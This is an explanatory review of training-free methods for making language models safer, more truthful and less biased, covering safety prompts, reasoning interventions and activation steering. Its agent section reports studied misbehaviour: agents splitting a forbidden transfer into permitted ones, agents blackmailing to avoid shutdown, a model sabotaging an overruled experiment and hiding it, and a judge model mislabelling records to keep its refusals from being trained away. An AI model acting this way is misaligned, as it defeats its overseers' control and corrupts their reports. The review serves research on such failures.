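# Improving the trustworthiness of language models without retraining them

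## What does it mean to improve a model without retraining it, and who needs to?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, first until it predicts ordinary writing well and then until it answers questions and declines dangerous requests. A released model may still give instructions for causing harm or repeat a popular misconception or stereotype. Its developers can train it further. Other people, and sometimes the developers too, change its behaviour without training. They rewrite the input text, alter the numbers the model computes as it runs, influence the choice of each word, recalculate some weights directly, or add a separate check around the model. Researchers call these training-free methods. A frozen model is one whose weights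 stay as its developers released them.

The field is young. All 27 papers collected in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) appeared after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The study divides trustworthiness into safety (declining harmful requests), truthfulness and freedom from social bias, and measures each separately. Of the 27 papers, 22 address safety by trying to reduce unsafe answers or resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

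### From text to the next token

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The input usually consists of a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator of the service, followed by the user's message.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each position on its own. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the computation as a running sum:

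new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The numbers a model computes along the way are its activations. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and carries a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position. Every layer adds to the same vector, so someone with access to it can add to it too, and the later layers will process the total as usual.

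After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. Subtracting 2 from the first logit would change these to 24.5, 66.5 and 9 percent, making the second token the most likely. A decoding procedure then picks either the most likely token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. The model appends that token to the text and runs again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass.

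### What post-training adds, and what it takes

Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which can continue a document but isn't specifically trained to answer or refuse questions. Post-training turns it into an instruct model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model sample requests with good answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from these comparisons to score new answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Newer methods also use tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

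All of these stages rely on gradients. A gradient measures, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimiser uses it to move all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Computing the gradient means working backwards through the model after each forward pass. Training therefore needs memory for the intermediate results and the optimiser's stored values, as well as for the weights.

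The Allen Institute for AI has documented its Olmo 3 models unusually fully. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, while post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion, less than one percent as many. Post-training took a larger share of the hardware time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, including about nine days of post-training. Part of those nine days went into running the same stage several times with different settings, which a single figure for "the training run" usually doesn't show.

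The compute needed for retraining varies enormously. One round of preference tuning on an 8-billion-parameter model took 11 GPU-hours and about 216 million tokens in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) cites 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes single runs across thousands of GPUs. So only some kinds of retraining are too expensive. For a small group, the data may well be harder to get than the compute, because someone has to write or collect good answers and decide which of two is better.

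### Where the line runs

Si and colleagues call a method training-free if it works "without gradient-based optimization" of the model or any auxiliary component, such as a guardrail. This definition includes prompting, changes to activations or weights that need only forward passes, and most changes to decoding. It excludes LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the standard lightweight form of fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 addition has about 65,500 trainable entries. That is far fewer, but the user still needs training data and has to backpropagate gradients through the model.

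*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "training-free" more loosely, for alignment "without heavily retraining LLMs". It includes Aligner, which trains a separate model to correct the first model's answers, and HarmAug, which trains a small safety classifier to imitate a large one. Neither qualifies under the stricter definition. A group that picks Aligner from a list of training-free techniques will still need a training set and a training run, unless someone has already released a suitable corrector.

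That last condition also points to a gap in the strict definition. Many methods use a helper that somebody else trained, such as a ready-made reward model or a guard model, which labels prompts or answers as allowed or not. Training the helper involved computing gradients, but using it doesn't. It makes sense to count using an existing helper as training-free and building one as training. The same issue arises with instruct models, which their developers have already trained at length. Pan and colleagues concede that a base model may need fine-tuning before training-free methods work on it.

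The steps from least to most effort look roughly like this:

| Step | What the user does | Gradients? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text only | Writes instructions or sample answers | None | Text in, text out |
| A few dozen examples and forward passes | Records activations and averages them | None | Activations |
| Borrowed helper model | Runs a released guard or reward model alongside | None for this user | Text; logits for some uses |
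| Calculated weight edit | Finds an unwanted direction and removes it from chosen matrices | None | Weights |
| Small trained probe | Fits a simple classifier to recorded activations | In the probe only | Activations |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | Through the model | Weights |
| Full retraining | Updates all the weights | Through the model | Weights and, for large models, a cluster |

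The order is approximate, because a weight edit can be quicker than a careful search for the right prompt. "Training-free" methods can still need tuning, such as choosing which layers to change and how strongly. Some also need far more than a few dozen examples; Si and colleagues used 2,000 pairs for one activation method.

### A borderline case

The probe in the fifth row causes the most trouble for the definition. Activation steering, in its plain form, needs no training at all. The user collects examples of a wanted behaviour and of its opposite, records the activations for both, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector, *v*. While the model writes, the user adds a multiple of it to the activations *h* at some layer:

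*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, find the direction another way. To steer towards honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model plays an agent that has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and a user asks about it. One version of the system prompt ends by telling the model to report truthfully, the other by telling it to deflect. They averaged the activations over each answer and fitted a logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each average by a coefficient, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability that the answer was honest. The coefficients, scaled to length one, are the steering direction. The fitting procedure, L-BFGS, uses gradients, so it counts as training under a literal reading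 of Si and colleagues' definition.

In practice the two methods seem to give similar directions. Herbster and colleagues compared the direction from their regression with the plain difference of averages, for two behaviours on each of two models. In three of the four cases the average cosine similarity was between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. The exception was honesty on Qwen3.6-27B, at 0.80, or an angle of about 37 degrees. The honest and dishonest activations overlapped more in that case, and the regression's direction separated them better. Unlike subtraction, the regression also gives a threshold between honest and dishonest activations, which their two more selective methods use to decide which tokens to steer. Fitting it involves gradients for only a few thousand coefficients, and these never pass through the language model.

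Other methods combine the two kinds of step. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early attempt to make models more truthful, trains one probe for each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention in a layer). According to *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), the probes only select the heads, and the vector to add comes from a difference of averages. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calculates its directions as differences but uses a regression to set how far to push for each prompt. Si and colleagues include AdaSteer among their 27 training-free papers, so they do not apply their own rule strictly. All three can fairly be called borderline, because they need close to the same computation as training-free methods but fall outside the wording of the rule.

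### What a user has to be able to reach

Someone using a chat window can change only the message. An API, which lets one program call another, normally adds control over the system prompt and lets the user run a second model on the output. At the next level, some methods need to read and change the full list of logits at every step, which is more access than commercial services generally offer. Steering requires reading and writing activations while the model runs. Editing requires the weights, and anyone who has those has all the other levels of access too.

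Si and colleagues classify methods by where they intervene. Input-level methods change the prompt and work on any model. Internal-level methods change activations or weights, and output-level methods change the logits or rewrite a draft. They write that the last two kinds apply only to open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published. Pan and colleagues classify methods by when they intervene, as pre-decoding, in-decoding or post-decoding. Their in-decoding group includes both steering and logit changes, which Si and colleagues put in separate groups. Pan and colleagues' summary table marks every in-decoding method as unusable on closed models.

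The two schemes disagree about individual methods. In LLM Self Defense, a model drafts a reply and a second query checks whether the draft is harmful. Si and colleagues class this as an input-level method because it adds a turn of prompting, while Pan and colleagues class it as post-decoding because it filters a finished answer. A third survey, *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes controls around the model, changes inside it and systems of several cooperating models. It puts decoding in the first group, among methods that suit API-only models. This only partly contradicts Si and colleagues, because asking for five answers and keeping the best needs only text, whereas altering the score of each candidate token needs the logits. Users therefore have to check what a method reads and changes to know whether they can apply it, since a label such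 as "output-level" is not enough.

### Three users

A team that has built a service on a closed model can write prompts, add sample answers, screen messages with a guard model and compare several replies. Until recently it might also have paid the provider to fine-tune a private copy. But OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations for self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, narrowed access again on July 2, and will let no existing customer start a new job from January 6, 2027. Copies that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Much of this market has therefore lost, or will soon lose, the option to fine-tune. The team must also expect the provider to retire its model. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old model and the replacement before they switch, and safety prompts need the same test.

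A small group with an open-weight model and one GPU has far more freedom. Si and colleagues ran models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 40-gigabyte A100s, and Zhao and colleagues did their steering experiments on a single A100. Such a group can use every method in the table down to the probe, and often LoRA as well. Its main constraint is model size. At two bytes per weight, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model alone take up 140 gigabytes, and Herbster and colleagues spread theirs over four GPUs. The group's choice is between a training-free method and a little training, and the low figure for preference tuning above suggests that it should not rule out training because of hardware alone.

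The third user is a large lab that could retrain its model but needs a change today, perhaps to block a new jailbreak. Nine days of post-training, even with the data and recipe ready, is too slow. The lab can deploy a new system prompt or filter at once, try it on a fraction of the traffic, and withdraw it if it does damage. Si and colleagues add that a lab can apply different rules to different customers, such as stricter refusals in a regulated industry, without keeping separate models. They also suggest using the refusals that such a patch produces as examples in the next round of fine-tuning. For this user, the training-free method is a stopgap until retraining. *Inference-Time Control* argues more broadly that runtime measures cannot replace a well-trained model, since attackers adapt to fixed filters and can recover knowledge that developers thought they had removed.

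### How researchers measure the effect

Six benchmarks recur in this literature. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with a wide range of harmful requests. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a common misconception and tests whether the model gives the true answer. BBQ tests for social bias with short scenarios in which a stereotype, such as one about age or ethnicity, suggests an answer that the text does not support. XSTest uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to measure over-refusal, which means declining requests that the model should answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects. MT-Bench consists of open-ended conversational tasks, and another language model grades the replies.

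The first three tests correspond to the three parts of trustworthiness, and the others show what an improvement makes worse. Si and colleagues score HarmBench by searching each reply for typical refusal phrases. A model that refused every request would get full marks on HarmBench and the worst possible score on XSTest.

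## How much can instructions and examples in the prompt achieve?

An operator can change a model's behaviour by adding text to its input. The text may state rules, show sample answers, or make the model examine a request before answering it. These methods rely on abilities the model already has. An instruct model follows instructions, and even a base model tends to continue whatever pattern its input sets up.

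### Five safety prompts

The simplest method is a safety system prompt. A widely used one came with Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023. It describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant that avoids harmful answers, and its wording stays the same for every request.

Self-Reminder is meant to counter jailbreaks, which often bury a harmful request in a long story or a set of false instructions. It adds text before the user's request telling the model to act responsibly, then repeats the point after the request, so a reminder is the last text the model processes before it begins its answer.

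Goal Prioritization combines a rule with examples. The rule puts safety above helpfulness. One example pairs a harmless request with a helpful answer, the other pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and the prompt also asks for a brief safety check before the final answer. An earlier method, In-Context Defense, uses only harmful requests and refusals, so its examples give the model no pattern for a request that it should answer. A short prompt in the style of Goal Prioritization, applied to a harmless question from XSTest, could read:

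> Safety comes before helpfulness. Check first whether a request could cause harm, then answer it or decline. For example, if someone asks how to keep basil alive indoors, give practical advice. If someone asks how to read a neighbour's private email, decline and explain why. Now respond to this request: How can I kill a Python process?

The question is about stopping a computer program. A model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse to answer, and the basil example should make a refusal less likely.

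SAGE addresses a gap between recognising harm and avoiding it. A model may label a request unsafe when asked to judge it, yet comply when given the request alone. SAGE therefore prompts the model to judge the request's safety before answering in the same reply, so the judgement becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its answer.

Intention Analysis uses two turns. In the first, the model writes down what the user is trying to achieve, including any concealed aim. In the second, it answers using both the request and its analysis. For the Python question, the model should conclude in the first turn that the user wants to stop a program, then give the command in the second.

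These prompts make models refuse more harmful requests, but on some models they also cause more over-refusal. Si and colleagues measured what they cost, using ordinary MT-Bench questions and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model:

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 86 | 324 | 8.62 |
| Llama 2 system prompt | 216 | 300 | 8.45 |
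| SAGE | 273 | 336 | 9.60 |
| Intention Analysis | 553 | 258 | 7.94 |
| Goal Prioritization | 896 | 240 | 8.16 |

Goal Prioritization made the input ten times longer, yet the answers arrived slightly sooner because they were shorter. A GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt together but must generate the answer one token at a time, so the shorter answers saved more time than the longer prompts added. The longer prompts still cost money, because commercial services charge for input tokens, and 810 extra tokens per request add up to 810 million over a million requests. Part of that cost is avoidable because the added text is the same every time. A server can compute the activations for a fixed opening passage once, store them, and reuse them for every request. This works for a system prompt or a fixed set of examples, but not for the new analysis that Intention Analysis generates for each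 user.

### Why would a prompt be enough?

A prompt of a few hundred tokens can make a model much more helpful and safe, even though developers may use billions of tokens of post-training for the same purpose. One explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 after their LIMA experiment, which produced a capable assistant by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples.

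LIMA supported the hypothesis indirectly. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models token by token. They generated answers to 1,000 requests with a Llama 2 chat model, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same request and answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 percent of positions and among the top three at 92.2 percent. Two other pairs of base and tuned models also disagreed strongly at only a few percent of positions. The disagreements mostly involved words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot", and became rarer as the answer went on.

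These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because at each position the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had begun. If the chat model opens with an apology and a refusal, the base model will probably continue the refusal, and those later positions count as agreement. For safety, the few tokens where the models differ may matter more than all the others, because the first words of a reply often determine whether it becomes a refusal or a set of instructions. But the same finding suggests why a prompt can help, since it has to change only a few early choices.

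Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a prompt for base models. It is 1,011 tokens long and consists of a system prompt adapted from Llama 2's and three fixed sample questions with answers. The questions are a query about renewable energy, a request to play a detective questioning a suspect, and a request for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers follow the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where appropriate, and a short summary. The answer to the third question expresses sympathy for the user, explains why torture is wrong and suggests better ways to deal with the theft.

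The test set had 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful or provocative ones. OpenAI's models scored replies to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and replies to the others from 1 to 5 on safety. The table gives the average of all six scores, then the safety score alone.

| Base model | Plain question template | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
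|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 / 1.57 | 4.33 / 4.29 | 4.47 / 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 / 4.92 | 4.44 / 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B, compressed to 4 bits | 3.33 / 1.50 | 4.74 / 4.96 | 4.67 / 5.00 |

The prompt matched or beat post-training on two of the three models. It also made them much safer, though apparently only because its text dealt with safety. The base models rarely refused without being shown how in the prompt. When the researchers instead retrieved sample answers to questions similar to the user's, Llama-2-7B's average rose to 3.72, but its safety score reached only 2.17. Going from three fixed examples to eight, with one of the new ones about safety, raised the safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 and lowered the other five scores.

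### What the replication found

URIAL's scores came from a test set that its own designers had assembled, and from models that are now several generations old. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind AdaSteer, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with nine base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* The developer's tuned version had the higher average in all nine cases. The gap was smallest for two models that Lin and colleagues had also tested, Llama-2-70B (7.11 against 7.20 out of 10) and the first version of Mistral-7B (6.67 against 6.85). It was widest for two stronger models, Llama-3-70B (6.40 against 8.74) and GPT-4 (6.50 against 8.99). These last two results suggest the opposite of Lin and colleagues' conclusion that tuning mattered less when the base model was strong.

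Much of the shortfall came from the second question in each MT-Bench conversation, which follows up on the first. GPT-4's base version with URIAL scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups. Each of URIAL's three examples contains only one question, and the models seem to have copied that format too. Adding a second question to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

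The replication also found that URIAL contributed less to the results than it had seemed to. Lin and colleagues decoded by always taking the most probable token and penalising repetition. Under those settings, a Mistral base model with no examples scored 6.61 on first questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At more random settings, the base model without examples did far worse, while the tuned model hardly changed. Post-training therefore helps partly by keeping a model's behaviour good even when the decoding settings are not carefully chosen.

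Scores on first questions levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, although newer models have room for hundreds. Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding many. Adding one example, the best of 100 candidates, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. With the same small number of examples, prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning on first questions but less well on follow-ups. These results concern helpfulness. The replication did not test safety, so the evidence for URIAL's high safety scores comes only from the original 200 requests.

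### Is safety a matter of style?

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test while words such as "knowledge" and "format" remain vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* instead defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. Prompts, small training sets and LoRA adapters all count as parts of such a program, so they can be compared on one scale. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many hard tasks need only a short program when that program can use a pretrained model.

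The base models started below 30 percent accuracy on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent. Across tasks, prompts with examples gave modest gains at the shortest program lengths, and further improvement required programs that trained the model on a little data or contained a trained addition. The smaller Olmo 3 base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, but after post-training, anything beyond roughly 10,000 bits made little difference. A short system prompt may have so much effect on an instruct model because post-training has already made the behaviour easy to elicit. However, the developers had included training data for the mathematics test in post-training, which could account for some of the drop in the number of bits needed.

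Other work distinguishes form from reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a small amount of supervised training taught a 1-billion-parameter model the right format, while its reasoning improved during later reinforcement learning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier results on style suggested.

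None of these three works measured refusals, so they leave open whether safety is a matter of style. Declining a plainly harmful request seems to be, and URIAL's scores fit that view. Recognizing a disguised request also requires the model to infer what the user wants. On this reading, it makes sense that Intention Analysis and SAGE use tokens to judge the request, whereas a system prompt only sets the manner of the reply.

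### How much depends on the wording

Si and colleagues warn that small changes in phrasing, or an unbalanced choice of examples, can make a prompt too strict or too weak. They tested each method only with its designers' own template, so their results do not show how much different wording would change the scores.

Experiments with base models show that some changes to the prompt matter far more than others. When Lin and colleagues replaced URIAL's three examples with three different ones, Mistral-7B's average went from 4.63 to 4.64. When Zhao and colleagues paired each answer in a set of six examples with the wrong question, Llama-3.1-8B's score on first questions dropped from 7.81 to 2.13. With only the answers shown, it scored 6.98. The model could evidently answer fairly well without the example questions, but it copied the mismatch when the prompt contained one. Removing URIAL's written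 rules had no clear effect on MT-Bench scores, but MT-Bench contains no harmful requests, so this result is little evidence about the rules' effect on safety.

Pan and colleagues point out that examples take space from the user's own text, and that very long inputs can make a model drift from the intended meaning. In their example, URIAL would use a quarter of the 4,096 tokens that a version of Llama 2 could accept. Llama-3.1-8B accepts 128,000 tokens, so space is now a smaller problem than whether a rule keeps its effect in a long text.

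### Writing into the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a rule in the prompt can be thousands of tokens away from the answer. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tests a way to put the rule closer to the answer. Whoever runs the model starts its reasoning with a fixed sentence, and the model continues from there. In the safety tests, the sentence was "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant."

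The main tests used Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. On XSTest, which includes 200 harmful requests alongside harmless ones, these models refused fewer than 20 percent of the harmful requests and answered almost all the harmless ones. The inserted sentence raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by about 40 percentage points. It reduced compliance with harmless requests by less than 2 points in the two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and by more in the 7-billion-parameter model. When the inserted sentence was combined with Goal Prioritization in the prompt, the largest model refused about 75 percent of the harmful requests, up from less than 20 percent, and answered about 95 percent of the harmless ones.

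The sentence worked best at the very start of the reasoning and less well in the middle or near the end, perhaps because a chain of reasoning is harder to change once it has taken a direction. Addressing the model as "you" instead of "I" made little difference. A longer, stricter passage made the model refuse more requests of both kinds. The researchers also found that in its later reasoning, the model attended mostly to its own earlier reasoning and little to the prompt. This would explain why the same advice has more effect in the reasoning than in the prompt.

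A similar sentence in the reasoning helped models ignore instructions hidden in the material they were processing. The largest model ignored 34.8 percent of such instructions without help, 46.2 percent with a reminder in the prompt, and 66.4 percent with both the reminder and the sentence. Using both lowered its score on the main task by less than one point. Most providers of closed models do not let customers write into the reasoning, with good reason, since an attacker could use the same access to begin it with a decision to comply. In practice, the method is mainly available to people who run open-weight models themselves.

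### Instructions to agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or an email account. Its rules are usually in a prompt, and breaking one can have consequences outside the conversation. Outright violations may be uncommon in ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave agents realistic tasks in which breaking a policy was a useful shortcut, and they rarely took it. They took it more often when it was more useful or the only way to finish, and raising the stakes described in the prompt had less effect. Agents can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with an ordinary task sometimes split a prohibited money transfer into several permitted ones.

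How well models follow instructions also depends on the kind of rule. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) placed agents in simulated economies and counted four types of violation. GPT-5.4 broke explicit rules in 3.5 percent of cases but privacy constraints in 33 percent, and for GLM-5 the figures were 2.7 and 41.7 percent. Explicit rules such as numerical limits leave little to interpret, whereas privacy requires a judgement about who may know what. But Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, broke even explicit rules in 54.6 percent of cases.

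Models can also become less likely to follow rules as a session gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models. Each model had to follow three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, a request for a detailed report tested whether the model still followed all eight rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of sessions at turn 5 and in 33 percent at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed records showed this difference between requirements and prohibitions. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any session length.

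The amount of text seems to cause the loss of compliance, since the number of turns had no clear effect once the analysis controlled for the number of tokens. Repeating the rules before the usual point of failure restored compliance and takes little effort. An operator who checks only that required items are present would miss the problem. It is uncertain how far the problem extends to safety, because all eight rules concerned formatting, and post-training reinforces refusals but not formatting. The models also read the rules from a file they opened in the second turn. They may give such a file less weight than a system prompt, so the experiment does not show that rules in a system prompt lose their effect as quickly.

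In the most worrying cases, a model understands an instruction and acts against it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that agents built on several developers' models would blackmail a user in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for other failures in newer models. In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment, and the project leader overrules it and says the decision is final. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. The researchers had adjusted their scenarios until failures occurred, so these rates don't indicate how often agents disobey in normal use.

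A second experiment varied the instruction. A model acting as a judge read records in which a Claude model had refused an operator's request on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to label each record as compliant or non-compliant with the operator's instructions. The right label was always "non-compliant", but the prompt included a warning that records with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of calls, and some of its written reasoning gave protecting the refusals as a goal. When the warning applied to the other label, the error rate fell to 16.7 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same change cut the error rate from 74.4 to 3.3 percent.

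Lynch and colleagues then kept the original warning and made the instructions stricter, saying that any refusal or delay counted as non-compliance, even for ethical reasons. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6 to 6.7 percent. However, it returned no valid label in 75.6 percent of calls, mostly because it declined to judge, so it gave the right label in only about 18 percent. With the same instructions, Opus 4.8 labelled 92.2 percent of the records correctly. The two models come from the same developer and had almost identical error rates under the stricter instructions. Readers would need to count the refusals as well to see that the instructions worked for Opus 4.8 but mostly led Mythos Preview to decline to judge.

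## How does steering a model's activations work, and what does it improve?

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. It is an alternative to prompting, which can fail because the model disregards the prompt or because someone else controls part of the text. In recent tests, steering made models much more honest, even when their instructions or fine-tuning worked against honesty. But when the user controls the prompt, a written instruction usually does better than a simple vector.

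### Finding a direction and adding it

Suppose a layer produced two numbers per token instead of several thousand. A researcher records these numbers while the model gives three honest and three dishonest answers, then averages them over each answer's tokens. The averages are (3, 4), (5, 2) and (4, 3) for the honest answers and (0, 0), (2, −2) and (1, −1) for the dishonest ones. Subtracting the dishonest mean, (1, −1), from the honest mean, (4, 3), gives the steering vector *v* = (3, 4).

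Later, partway through a dishonest answer, the model computes *h* = (2, −1) at that layer. Steering adds the same α*v* at every token, giving *h*′ = *h* + α*v*. With α = 1, *h*′ is (5, 3), close to the honest mean. With α = 0.5, it is (3.5, 1), between the two groups. With α = 3, it is (11, 11), far from anything the model computed for either kind of answer, and at such strengths the text tends to become repetitive or incoherent.

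The user has to choose which layer and tokens to steer, and how strongly. Herbster and colleagues tried every layer in two models and found that steering worked best at layers 26 to 29 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and at layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, so each new model needs its own search. Once the settings are known, steering adds almost no running time. Llama took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and 60.6 to 61.3 with it, a difference within measurement noise.

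Steering grew partly out of work with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Probes could often tell true statements from false ones even when the model's own answer was false. Inference-Time Intervention (2023) tried to make the answers more truthful by shifting the activations of the attention heads whose probes were most accurate. Activation Addition (2023) showed that a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", could yield a vector that changed the sentiment of a text. Contrastive Activation Addition (2024) averaged over many pairs, so the vector depended less on the wording of any one. It used these vectors to control sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

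### Steering only the tokens that need it

Adding a fixed vector also moves tokens that need no correction. In the example, an activation of (4, 2) already looks honest, but adding *v* sends it to (7, 6). Herbster and colleagues therefore designed two methods that first measure each token's position along the direction of *v*, called its projection ρ. Both methods scale *v* to length one, which here gives *v̂* = (0.6, 0.8), and take the dot product of *v̂* and the activation. For (2, −1), ρ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4. The honest mean lies at 4.8 and the dishonest mean at −0.2.

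Their logistic regression supplies a boundary *m* between the two groups. Both methods leave a token alone if it lies on the honest side. If ρ is below *m*, they change it as follows:

Steer to target: *h*′ = *h* + (*s* − ρ)*v̂*

Steer to mirror: *h*′ = *h* + 2α(*m* − ρ)*v̂*

The target *s* is the honest mean plus a chosen number of standard deviations, and every low token moves to that same position. Mirroring with α = 1 moves a token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary, so a token far below it moves a long way and one just below it hardly moves. With the boundary at 2.3, the target at the honest mean and α = 1, three tokens would change like this:

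| Projection before | Fixed vector | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 2.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 4.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The settings that worked best were much stronger. For honesty on Llama, both the fixed vector and the mirror used α = 4, and the target lay 36 standard deviations above the honest mean. This distance is probably less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation is for averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens.

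### How much honesty and compassion came back

The main experiment tested whether steering could undo the effect of a system prompt that told the model to misbehave. The honesty tests used 112 new scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and the prompt told it to deflect questions. For compassion, the researchers derived a second direction from 50 messages by people in distress, with warm and dismissive replies, and tested it on 40 more messages. Another language model, GPT-oss-120B, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence.

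| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |
| Hostile system prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
| Hostile prompt, fixed vector | 75 | 78 | 80 | 71 |
| Hostile prompt, target | 77 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
| Hostile prompt, mirror | 62 | 71 | 54 | 78 |

Compassion returned almost to its normal level. Honesty recovered less, especially with mirroring, which closed 55 percent of the gap on Llama and 37 percent on Qwen. Qwen's honesty score of 54 is in the judge's range for non-committal avoidance, which means many of those answers were still evasive. Coherence stayed between 87 and 95 throughout.

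Much of the gain depended on steering the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's. When the researchers steered only the answer, Llama's honesty reached just 38 to 42. Steering seems to work here partly by weakening the hostile instruction as the model reads it.

The methods differed sharply in how much they reduced general ability. Llama scored 82.2 percent on MMLU without steering. Under honesty steering, it scored 78.9 percent with the mirror, about 69 with the fixed vector and 65.8 with the target method. The mirror lowered the score least but also recovered the least honesty. The target method lowered it most because ordinary text, such as exam questions, fell near or below Llama's honesty boundary, so the method steered tokens that had nothing to do with honesty. On Qwen, the target method lowered the score by less than one point. Anyone who uses a threshold therefore needs to check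 where everyday text falls relative to it.

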